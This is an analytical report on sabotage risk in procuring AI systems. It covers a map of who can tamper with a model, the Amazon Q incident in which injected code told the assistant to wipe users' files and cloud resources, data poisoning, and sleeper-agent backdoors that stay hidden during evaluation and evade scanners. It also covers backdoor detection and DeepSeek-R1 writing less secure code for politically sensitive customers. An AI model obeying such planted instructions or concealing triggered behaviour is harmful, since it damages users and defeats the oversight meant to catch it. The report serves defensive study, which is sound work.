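# Sabotage risk in buying AI systems, and what allied suppliers do and do not solve

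## Listing who could tamper with a purchased AI system

Sabotage risk in AI procurement is the risk that somebody with access to a purchased AI system secretly turns it against the buyer. Few governments or firms train large AI models themselves. They buy access to a model from a developer, often through a cloud company that runs it and a contractor that fits it into existing software, and each of these has its own suppliers. Since 2024, for example, United States defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, and the Department of War (the Pentagon) receives it through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. To judge the risk, a buyer has to start by listing everyone with access to the system and what each of them could do to it.

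### Sabotage and four harms that resemble it

In this report, sabotage means a deliberate, hidden act that makes a purchased system fail, misbehave or leak when the saboteur wants it to. In July 2025, an outsider attempted this against Amazon Q Developer, an AI assistant that programmers install in the code editor Visual Studio Code, by slipping malicious code into an official release. The code instructed the assistant to delete the user's local files and cloud resources. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) lists storage, running servers and user accounts among the targets. The code reached customers, but a syntax error kept it from running, according to *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, AWS.

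An unintended failure can look much the same to the buyer as sabotage. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, which has more safeguards than the version for national security customers, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to resolve the problem. Government lawyers later cited the episode repeatedly in a lawsuit over the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic as a security risk. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, records no sign that the CDC itself thought the limits were malicious or even negligent.

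A supplier's openly stated restrictions are deliberate, but the buyer can read them before signing. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Suppliers may also restrict who can buy. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A buyer who finds such terms inconvenient or unacceptable can go elsewhere. The terms would become sabotage only if the supplier enforced them by secretly changing the product.

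In a cut-off order, a government uses sanctions or export controls to make a supplier stop serving a customer. If a state puts a foreign ministry's contractor on a sanctions list, the supplier has to close the contractor's account, even if both sides were happy with the contract. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 is an example of a cut-off order.

Compelled disclosure leaves the system working as before, though it can be as hidden as sabotage. For example, a cloud company served with a court warrant may copy a customer's stored prompts for investigators, and the customer may never learn of it. A compelled modification, which is an order to change the product itself, is harder to distinguish from sabotage. If the order is secret, the buyer faces a deliberate, hidden alteration, and it matters little to the buyer that the person who made it was obeying the law.

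Distinguishing these harms helps buyers choose defences, because a defence against one often does nothing against another. Testing may find a planted fault, but it cannot prevent an order to cut off service. A second supplier helps when the first one disappears, but does not protect data that the first one already holds.

### What the buyer receives

An AI system is a bundle of parts, and people can tamper with any of them. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, lists five components: data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services, which include hosting. The directorate first published the guidance in October 2025 and reissued it in March 2026 jointly with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the directorate's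 summary of changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), the partners kept the structure and added advice on quarantining data, testing models and revising an organisation's risk management.

Data means the text, images or records from which a model learns, and any documents the system looks up while it works. In data poisoning, an attacker changes this data to degrade the model or teach it to respond wrongly to one particular feature. The attacker doesn't need access to the developer. Sheh and Geappen (2025) explain in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, drawing on earlier research, that many large training sets are lists of links to other people's websites, so someone who re-registers an expired domain on the list controls what the next download takes from that domain. The eight agencies advise buyers to test outside data on isolated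 machines before moving it inside, to prefer reputable sources, and to compare checksums, which are short codes that change whenever a file changes. They caution that a matching checksum proves only that the file is the one its publisher released, so it cannot reveal tampering before publication.

The model itself is mostly a file of weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. The agencies describe several ways to abuse the file. Some file formats can execute code when a user opens them, and malicious files of this kind have got past the security checks of popular model-sharing sites. Malware can also be split into pieces and hidden among the weights. An attacker may also alter the weights to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays hidden until the model receives a particular input, called the trigger. Researchers have deliberately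 built such models to see whether tests catch them. The agencies recommend formats that cannot execute code, and suppliers who document their data sources and known limitations. They also want buyers to test performance at the start and periodically afterwards, and to keep a register of the exact model versions that have been verified, tested and approved. They suggest running several models on the same problem and investigating disagreements, though they concede that this may not be worth the expense for lower-risk uses.

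Software here means the libraries and tools around the model. Much of it comes from public repositories, where attackers can trick people into installing malicious code by giving it a convincing name. In 2022 attackers uploaded a package called "torchtriton" that imitated a component of PyTorch, a widely used AI toolkit, and stole data from the machines it was installed on. For software, the agencies mostly repeat ordinary security advice: checking digital signatures, scanning for malware, keeping an inventory of components, and giving each program only the permissions it needs.

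The agencies also tell buyers to treat AI hardware like other hardware. But the specialised processors that run AI models have their own drivers and firmware (the low-level software inside a device), which give an attacker more software to tamper with. Buyers should therefore insist on signed drivers and firmware, have machines verify their own software at start-up, keep logs, and administer the machines over a separate network.

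Third-party services range from rented storage to whole systems that the supplier builds and runs. For these services, the agencies' advice is largely about the contract, which may restrict the supplier's use of the customer's data for training, specify separate cloud locations, grant audit rights, set continuity requirements and define each side's responsibilities.

The component list is a good inventory of parts, but a buyer worried about sabotage also needs a list of people who could tamper with the system. The agencies' question about third-party services concerns a supplier's "poor cyber hygiene", meaning a careless supplier through whom a criminal gets in. They write much less about suppliers who tamper on purpose or under orders. They note that ownership can affect a system and may change over time, and they remind buyers to watch for data that goes abroad.

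### Who can reach the system

Sheh, an AI researcher at Johns Hopkins University, and Geappen, an independent researcher, sort the people who could tamper with an AI system by role, into those who create, host, integrate or use a part of it. One company may fill several roles. The integrator, usually the contractor the buyer deals with, deserves more attention than it tends to get. It could tamper with the system without touching the model's weights, because it may write the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before any user's question, and it decides which of the buyer's records the model can consult.

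What each party can do depends heavily on how the supplier delivers the model. A hosted model runs on the supplier's or a cloud company's computers, and the buyer reaches it over a network. Some governments have a hosted model placed in an isolated cloud, cut off from the public internet and from the developer. With self-hosted weights, the buyer runs the model on computers it controls. The table lists what each party could do by technical means or legal order, regardless of what its contract permits.

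| Party | Hosted model | Hosted model in an isolated government cloud | Self-hosted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | **Alter:** yes, at any time if it runs the service. **Withdraw:** yes. **Read data:** yes if it runs the service; otherwise only what the host passes on. | **Alter:** only before delivery or in a new version. **Withdraw:** no, but it can stop supplying new versions. **Read data:** no. | **Alter:** only before delivery or in a new version. **Withdraw:** not the copy in hand. **Read data:** no, unless accompanying software reports back. |
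| Cloud host | **Alter:** yes, by swapping the model or its settings. **Withdraw:** yes. **Read data:** yes, unless encryption prevents it. | **Alter, withdraw, read data:** possible for staff who administer the machines. | No access where the buyer owns the machines. On rented machines, possibly all three. |
| Integrator | **Alter:** the instructions and the choice of model; the weights only if it trains them further. **Withdraw:** yes, its own product. **Read data:** whatever passes through its software. | The same powers, for as long as the government lets it work inside the cloud. | **Alter:** yes, weights included, if it installs or maintains them. **Withdraw:** its software and support. **Read data:** yes, while it has access. |
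| Outside intruder | **Alter, withdraw, read data:** yes, after breaking into any party above. Poisoned data can also alter the model. | **Alter:** most easily before delivery. **Withdraw, read data:** only after crossing the isolation. | **Alter:** through a poisoned download or a break-in. **Withdraw, read data:** only after breaking into the buyer's network. |
| Supplier's government | **Alter:** by compelled modification. **Withdraw:** by cut-off order. **Read data:** by compelled disclosure. | **Alter:** by an order to the developer before delivery, or to the host. **Withdraw:** through the host; it can also stop new versions. **Read data:** through the host. | **Alter:** only future versions. **Withdraw:** updates and support, not the copy in hand. **Read data:** no, unless a supplier holds a copy. |

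The best evidence for any cell concerns the developer of a model in an isolated government cloud. In the California lawsuit, Anthropic's head of public sector said that the company hands Claude over to the Pentagon or a main contractor, and after that cannot access, alter or shut down the model on the Pentagon's systems or see anyone's prompts. He said a monitoring tool records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot change how the model behaves. The company told a federal appeals court in Washington much the same, and Axios, in *Anthropic* (2026), summarised the claim as the absence of any "kill switch". The witness works for the interested party, but his account carries more weight because the Pentagon, which has access to the systems, did not dispute it.

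The other cells rest on simpler reasoning about who operates which machine, and a particular contract or design may narrow them. A buyer should fill in the table again for each purchase and ask the supplier to prove every "no". The government row covers what an order could achieve, not whether a given state may lawfully issue it. The row does not apply when the Pentagon buys from an American company, because the buyer is part of the supplier's government, but it may be the most important row for an allied ministry buying the same product.

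When a buyer isolates an AI system or hosts it itself, the developer's opportunity to tamper with it shifts to the moment of delivery. A deployed Claude model is static. Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software and must train a new model to replace it entirely, and the cloud providers and the Pentagon test each replacement before anyone uses it. During the lawsuit, a Pentagon official first warned in March 2026 that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation, but a week later his second declaration discussed only the risk in model updates. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California observed that many defence software vendors could try to slip an unwanted function into an update. The risk is real, but it applies to nearly every supplier whose product the buyer cannot fully inspect.

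### How the list goes wrong

A careful table doesn't help a buyer who has listed the wrong names in it. In March 2026 Cursor, a company that sells AI tools to programmers, launched a coding model, Composer 2, without mentioning that it was derived from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits the discovery to Moonshot employees who examined the product, while eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) credits users who noticed references to Kimi. Cursor then confirmed the model's origin, and one of its employees said the base model accounted for roughly a quarter of the computing effort, according to eWeek, or of the initial training, according to The Decoder.

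Moonshot publicly congratulated Cursor. Its statement, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), said that the arrangement was an authorised commercial partnership and that Cursor accessed Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI. A customer who had written only "Cursor" in the developer's row should therefore have added Moonshot there and entered Fireworks in the host's row. These reports contain no allegation that anyone tampered with the model, and since Fireworks ran it, Moonshot's most likely opportunity to do so would have been before it released the weights. But a buyer with a rule against Chinese-developed models would have broken it unknowingly.

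American agencies and their contractors faced the same difficulty when President Trump ordered every federal agency on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology. The California court later held the order unlawful. Defence contractors were already selling the government products that contained Claude or that they had made with its help. Their trade associations told the court that members faced a compliance crisis and had no clear guidance for cases where Anthropic-assisted work was already embedded in what they sold. On 2 March, the Department of Health and Human Services instructed its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which is the inventory described here.

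Many organisations seem to know too little about their AI supply chains, though the evidence is limited. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre report that 78% of participants in a workshop had only a limited or partial view of their organisation's AI supply chain. The survey had 18 respondents from 13 organisations, so 78% is probably 14 people. But the respondents came from government, industry and start-ups to discuss supply-chain security, so they probably knew more about it than most.

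Sheh and Geappen give two hypothetical medical cases in which the list is correct on the day of purchase but the product later stops matching it. In one, a hospital's chatbot normally relies on a specialised medical model but switches to a general one, without notifying the doctors, when the specialised model is unavailable. In the other, an update to a tablet adds an AI-assisted keyboard, and staff keep typing patient records without noticing. Neither case involves malice, but a saboteur could use either route, because the buyer approved a product name and the product under that name has changed.

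The Amazon Q attack took this path. According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), the person who claimed responsibility said the first submission to the project's public code repository was made on 13 July 2025. The official release followed on 17 July. AWS traced the entry to an access token with excessive permissions, which let the attacker commit code that the build process then automatically included in the release. Programmers had installed the extension more than 964,000 times since its launch, but that total does not show how many received the malicious version. A customer who vetted Amazon Q in June would have approved a sound product, and a checksum would not have helped in July because Amazon itself had published the malicious version.

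Further training also lets an attacker tamper with a model after it has been approved. Plexal and the Oxford centre describe an attacker who poisons the data a service provider uses to adapt a finished model to a customer's needs. By then the model may already have passed its security checks, and the certificate from those checks stays on file even though the model has since changed.

The eight agencies' main remedy for an incomplete list is an AI bill of materials, in which the supplier names the models, data and other components in its product. They advise buyers to require one and keep it current. It is worth having, but the standards for such documents are still in development, and Sheh and Geappen note that most makers of large models let customers trace very little of what lies upstream. The document also depends on the honesty of whoever fills it in. Cursor's customers could have asked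 for one and still not have seen Kimi's name. At a minimum, the buyer should find out who created each model and which exact version is used, and should forbid the integrator to switch models without notice.

The register of approved versions is the better tool against late changes, provided that the buyer's systems refuse anything not on it. Under that rule, the July release of Amazon Q would not have been installed until somebody had tested it. But the rule also delays security fixes. Amazon's remedy for the bad release was another update, which a buyer with a slow approval process would have had to rush through.

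## Testing a model for planted faults, and what a clean result is worth

A register of approved versions is only as reliable as the tests used to approve them. Ordinary faults tend to show up when a buyer tries the model on a large sample of real work, but saboteurs design backdoors to pass that kind of trial. A buyer who holds the weights can also scan them for signs of a backdoor. Scanners miss some backdoors and flag some clean models, so how much a clean result should reassure the buyer depends on how often each error happens and how likely a backdoor seemed before the scan.

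### How a backdoor works

A language model learns from examples. If an attacker makes some of them pair a trigger with a chosen response, the model learns that pairing too. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) compares the result to a conditional instruction that the model has absorbed. The instruction is stored in the weights, mixed in with the model's ordinary abilities, so a malware scanner, which looks for malicious code, will not find it.

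In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, independent researcher Khilar (2026) trained small models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a backdoored version, starting the question with "Quartz ledger:" makes the model agree with the user, so it accepts Quito as the capital of Peru if the user suggests it. Without the phrase, the backdoored model answers about 88% of questions correctly, the same as a clean model. A backdoor's attack success rate is the share of prompts containing the trigger on which it works.

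A trigger can be a combination of ordinary details in a prompt rather than an odd phrase. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) built a model that gives politically slanted answers only when a prompt both claims a federal affiliation and asks for a policy position. Private customers could use such a model for years without seeing the fault, which would appear only when a government agency asked for policy advice.

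The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 Anthropic paper by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models to be helpful during evaluation and to turn harmful when they met a cue found in deployment. The cue could be as ordinary as the current year in the system prompt, which is why, according to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), such models pass standard safety evaluations. These backdoors survived the usual kinds of safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model out of it. As Haselhorst and colleagues summarise the finding, adversarial training can even teach a model to hide its trigger better.

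Later work has qualified this result. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which a simple classifier, reading the model's internal activity, recognised when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. A specialised form of retraining also made backdoors easier to remove without knowing the trigger. Ordinary safety training still offers no assurance that backdoors have been removed, so a supplier who says a model has been through it has given the buyer no evidence about them.

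### How little poisoned data it takes

Until recently, researchers assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an unrealistic volume of text for the largest models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

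Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training data that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

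The team saw the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made a partly trained open model switch from English to German. They saw it again in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. They taught Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Whether the attack worked depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to Llama.

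This makes tampering by an outside intruder a more serious risk for a buyer. A few hundred planted pages in a developer's web crawl may be enough to create a backdoor, and a contractor who fine-tunes a model on outside data faces the same risk. But Souly and colleagues did not show that such a backdoor would reach a finished commercial product. They did not test whether it survives realistic later stages of training, and further training on clean data slowly weakened the English-to-German backdoor. They also leave open whether a more complicated behaviour, such as a harmful action in one particular setting, would take more documents.

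### Why acceptance tests miss it

An acceptance test measures how well the model does the buyer's work, which a backdoor hardly changes. The models that Souly's team poisoned during fine-tuning did about as well as the clean ones on standard benchmarks. The tester therefore has to hit the trigger to find the backdoor, and the chance of that can be very small.

Suppose one in a million of the prompts a tester might write triggers the backdoor. Each test then has a 0.999999 probability of missing it. The probability that 100,000 independent tests all miss it is 0.999999 to the power of 100,000, or about 90.5%, which leaves a 9.5% chance of at least one hit. In general, the chance of at least one hit is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the share of prompts that trigger the backdoor and *n* is the number of tests.

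| Share of prompts that set off the backdoor | Number of tests | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 100,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 in a million | 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 in a million | 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 3,000,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | more than 99.9% |

The table overstates the chance of finding a fault in two ways. It assumes that the tests are independent, but running the same 1,000 prompts a hundred times gives little more than 1,000 chances to trigger the fault. It also assumes that reviewers notice every hit. They can easily spot gibberish but may miss a subtle security hole in otherwise good code. If they notice only half of the hits, the 9.5% falls to 4.9%.

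Other evidence favours the tester. Microsoft found that backdoors in language models are often "fuzzy", meaning that part of a trigger, or a corrupted version, frequently sets them off. In some models a single word-piece is enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger produced harmful responses, wherever they appeared in the prompt. If ten prompts in a million set off a backdoor instead of one, the chance of setting it off at least once in 100,000 tests rises from 9.5% to 63%. But a buyer can't count on this, because in the fine-tuning experiments by Souly's team, the models mostly ignored phrases that merely resembled the trigger.

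More random testing will not realistically find a trigger that is an arbitrary phrase. One of the models that Khilar studied has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens (words and word-pieces), so there are about 119 trillion possible three-token sequences. Testers do better to consider what a saboteur would want. A backdoor aimed at one buyer has to respond to something that occurs in that buyer's work, such as its name, its location, the systems it runs or a date. A tester can therefore give the model the same tasks with and without these details and compare the answers. Dates need particular care, because a test in 2026 will not set off a trigger that depends on the year 2027 unless the tester tells the model that it is 2027.

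### Scanning the model itself

The largest public effort to find backdoors by inspecting models was TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. From 2020, competing teams wrote detectors for finished models, and government testers ran them on models the teams had not seen. The final report, in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. In weight analysis, the detector searches the weights for statistical oddities without running the model. This is fast, but it works best on small models with clean ones for comparison, and it degrades badly on large ones. In trigger inversion, the detector works backwards from suspicious behaviour to the input that causes it. This takes far more computing but was arguably more successful, especially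 as the models grew.

The detectors' scores depended heavily on the kind of backdoor. In a 2024 round on large language models, where every backdoor had an attack success rate above 95%, detectors from four teams separated poisoned models from clean ones perfectly. The evaluators then ran the four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. Performance varied widely, and the worst result was about as good as guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round on question-answering models, most detectors lost little when the backdoors were weaker. Still, a saboteur may be content with a weak backdoor, because a fault that works one time in three is enough in a system that handles thousands of requests a day.

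False alarms troubled the programme throughout. Clean models sometimes learn shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker can exploit some of these shortcuts as if they were backdoors, and Reese and colleagues call these "natural" trojans. An alarm may therefore point to a real weakness that nobody planted. The detectors were also very sensitive to details of how the poisoned models had been trained, such as the number of passes through the data, which suggests that teams had tuned their detectors to each round of the competition.

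The programme concluded that nobody has a dependable way to remove a backdoor without harming the rest of the model, so the safe response to a confirmed backdoor is to reject the model. Its evaluations did not cover models with more than seven billion parameters, advanced reasoning models or agents (systems that take actions on the user's behalf). These make up much of what governments and firms now want to buy.

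Newer methods concentrate on language models. Microsoft's scanner, released in February 2026, relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the data that poisoned them. It gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data, then searches them for strings that act like triggers, for example by drawing the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code, where the output varies. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

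The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. A scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would do the same about one time in eighteen. The scanner also relies on the model having memorised data, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation when they tried it on a backdoor of their own.

Their own method doesn't need it. They take a public model that they presume to be clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the imitation doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, and the two models diverge when a prompt comes close to the trigger. The team ranked 518 groups of prompts by how far the models diverged, and scored each ranking from 0 to 1 by how near the top it placed the groups related to the backdoor. For a model that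 responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter, the ranking scored 0.78, where a random order would score 0.18. For a reconstruction of the 2024 sleeper agent, it scored 0.40, where a random order would score 0.17. The researchers had deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts, but a buyer with a narrower collection might find less.

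Khilar's method compares the suspect model's weights, without running the model, with those of the original model and several clean fine-tuned versions. It looks for a token to which the suspect has become unusually sensitive. On two small models, it correctly named part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then trained models to evade the method. The method failed on all of them, and their backdoors worked as well as before. Haselhorst and colleagues report better results against an attacker who knew their own method, because hiding the backdoor also weakened it, but they tried only one kind of evasion.

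These three methods need the model's files. Customers of a hosted model have to rely on a scan by the supplier or by an outside laboratory that the supplier allows in, which is one argument for self-hosting. Customers can monitor a model's answers whether or not they host it. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes a monitor that compares the meaning of a model's responses with a safe baseline and inserts questions with known answers. The reported accuracy is 92.5% with no false alarms, so every error was a missed attack. A monitor like this can raise an alarm only after the trigger has arrived, so it limits the damage from a backdoor but cannot show before purchase that a model has none.

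### What theory says about undetectable backdoors

Better scanners may not close the gap entirely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, published in 2022 by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, proves that, under certain assumptions, no efficient test can tell some backdoored networks from clean ones, even with access to all the weights. According to Khilar's summary, the proof covers two simple kinds of network, each with two layers and randomly chosen features. It also assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. Cryptographers routinely make assumptions of this type, but nobody has proved them.

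Later papers, according to Khilar's summary, extend the idea to larger image-recognition models. For a certain class of deep networks, one of them drops the assumption that the inspector has limited computing power. None of these proofs concerns the commercial language models a ministry would buy.

However, all of them assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly. Somebody who can only slip poisoned examples into the training data is in a weaker position, because the model has to learn the trigger from those examples. Khilar cites an argument that an inspector with the weights can reconstruct any trigger that training can install. If that is right, scanning offers more protection against an outsider who poisons web pages than against the developer, a contractor who trains the model, or an intruder who reaches the training systems. A buyer worried about a hostile supplier fears those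 last three most, and a clean scan can never prove that they planted nothing.

### What an alarm or a clean scan is worth

As a second invented example, suppose that 1% of the models on offer are backdoored, and that a scanner catches 80% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of clean models. Out of 10,000 models, 100 are backdoored, and the scanner catches 80 and misses 20. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 clean models and passes the other 9,405. Of the 575 models flagged, 80 are backdoored, so a flagged model has about a 14% chance of having a backdoor. Of the 9,425 models that pass, 20 are backdoored, or about 0.2%.

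| Share of models backdoored | Backdoors caught | False alarms on clean models | Chance of a backdoor after an alarm | Chance of a backdoor after a clean scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 5% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 5% | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 80% | 5% | 64% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 80% | 1% | 45% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 80% | 20% | 3.9% | 0.25% |
| 1% | 20% | 5% | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 1% | 1% |

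How much a clean scan should reassure the buyer depends mostly on the catch rate and the buyer's starting suspicion. The false-alarm rate has almost no effect on this, though it greatly affects what an alarm means. Most published catch rates come from tests in which the attacker had not prepared for the scanner. A competent saboteur will have read the same papers as the buyer and tried the public scanners before delivery, so the last two rows are more realistic than the first for such an attacker. If the scanner flags backdoored and clean models equally often, a clean scan gives the buyer no information about whether the model is backdoored.

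The starting figure of 1% is a guess, and a buyer should not use the same figure for every supplier. If what the buyer knows about a supplier suggests a 10% risk, a clean scan lowers it to 2.3%, which is still more than twice the 1% assumed for an average model before scanning. Whether that is tolerable depends on the use, so a ministry might accept it in a system that summarises press articles but not in one that guards its network.

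An alarm is a reason to investigate, but the model is still probably clean, with a 14% chance of a backdoor. A second scanner helps if it makes different mistakes. In TrojAI, combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those of a single team. If the second scanner had the same error rates as the first and its errors were unrelated, alarms from both would raise the chance of a backdoor from 14% to 72%. The true figure would be lower, because a natural trojan might well set off both scanners. If a scanner reports a candidate trigger, the best follow-up is to try it. If the model misbehaves whenever the phrase is present and behaves normally whenever it is absent, the buyer knows the fault exists without relying on the statistics.

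### Bad output and the question of intent

Even a fault that anyone can reproduce may not be sabotage, because sabotage has to be deliberate. In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. CrowdStrike's researchers ran the published weights themselves, which rules out filters in DeepSeek's app or online service as the cause.

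CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test in which researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 irrelevant descriptions of the customer, such as a financial institution in Taiwan or an organisation run by Uyghurs. They sent each combination five times, for 30,250 prompts per model, and had another language model grade the code for security. On 85 responses that a person also graded, the automatic grader identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt contained no description, and in 27.2% when the customer was an industrial control system in Tibet.

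CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, which is relative to the starting rate. The absolute increase is eight vulnerable programs in every hundred. Each description received 250 responses (50 tasks, each run five times), so the comparison is between about 68 vulnerable programs and about 48. One gap of that size among 121 descriptions could be luck, but mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong all led to significantly less secure code, which strengthens the case. The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after drafting a full plan for the answer in its reasoning.

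CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to establish the cause of this behaviour, which resembles a backdoor with a political trigger. It considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law demands, in general terms, that AI services be loyal to party values, and CrowdStrike suggests that training for this loyalty may have taught the model to associate certain names with something bad. That association could then have made the model's work worse. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of behaviour makes it behave badly elsewhere.

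The explanation is plausible but untested, and the output would look much the same whether or not the fault was intended. To establish intent, an investigator would need evidence from outside the model, such as the training data, internal instructions or a witness. The precision of a fault can also count as evidence. A side effect could easily account for a general decline in quality across several disfavoured subjects, but it is an unlikely reason for a model to always insert the same exploitable flaw for one named ministry.

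A buyer can decide whether to use the model without knowing whether anybody intended the flaws. A Tibetan organisation has good reason to avoid DeepSeek-R1 for programming either way. Intent matters when the buyer wants to accuse the supplier, exclude it under a sabotage law or distrust its other products. Other suppliers' products may have the problem too. CrowdStrike found the same biases, often in more extreme form, in a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. A customer who had checked only the origin of the base model would have recorded an American developer and missed the source of the fault.

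### What hashes, signatures and provenance records prove

A scan's result applies only to the file that was scanned, so the buyer needs to know that it is running that same file. It can check this by comparing the two files' checksums, or hashes. A digital signature links the hash to a key that only the publisher should hold, so the buyer can also tell who issued the file. A provenance record is a set of signed statements about which data and code went into the model, whose machines it was built on, and who handled it afterwards.

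With these tools, a buyer can rule out tampering between signing and installation. That covers download sites, storage companies and contractors who only pass the file along.

Signatures, like checksums, cannot reveal tampering that happened before they were made. If an employee of the developer planted a backdoor before the model was signed, the signature shows only that the model has not changed since then. A provenance record can correctly list a poisoned data set without anybody knowing that it is poisoned. The record can also be false, because its signature shows who made a statement, not whether the statement is true. Someone who steals the publisher's key can also sign an altered model.

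If investigators later discover that somebody poisoned a popular data set, a buyer with good provenance records can find out the same day which of its models were trained on it.

The customer of a hosted model has no file to hash and normally takes the host's word for which version is running. Remote attestation partly solves this problem. Hardware in the host's machine signs a statement of what the machine has loaded, and the customer compares that statement with the approved hash. *Introducing the LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI) for Trustworthy AI* (Ahi, Agrawal and Valizadeh, 2026) proposes cryptographic attestation together with continuous checks while the model runs, partly as a defence against altered weights. Like a hash, attestation identifies the model but does not show that it is sound.

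### When to test again

A model needs a new scan whenever its hash changes. Supplier updates, fine-tuning by the integrator, and compression to run on cheaper machines all change the weights, and therefore the hash. The buyer learns little from repeating the same scan on an unchanged file.

A model's behaviour can change while its weights stay the same. When the integrator rewrites the system prompt, connects new tools or gives the model access to new documents, a trigger that never occurred before may start to occur. When CrowdStrike changed only a few words in the system prompt, the quality of the model's code changed too. After changes like these, the buyer should repeat the behavioural tests in the new setting but need not repeat the weight scan.

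New information is also a reason to recheck an old model. A buyer who has kept copies of its approved files can run a better scanner on them when one appears. News about the supplier, such as a break-in at its training systems or a change of owner, matters too. If such news raises the buyer's pre-scan estimate of the chance of a planted fault from 1% to 10%, the estimate after the same clean scan rises from 0.2% to 2.3%, although the model has not changed.

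If a hosted model comes without attestation, the buyer should test it on a schedule, because testing may be the only way to learn that the model has changed. The buyer can detect changes by rerunning a fixed set of prompts and comparing the answers with recorded ones, allowing for normal variation. It should keep these prompts secret and add new ones each time, since a host that knows the prompts can send them to the approved model and everything else to another.

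## Rating the supplier: country, owners and conduct

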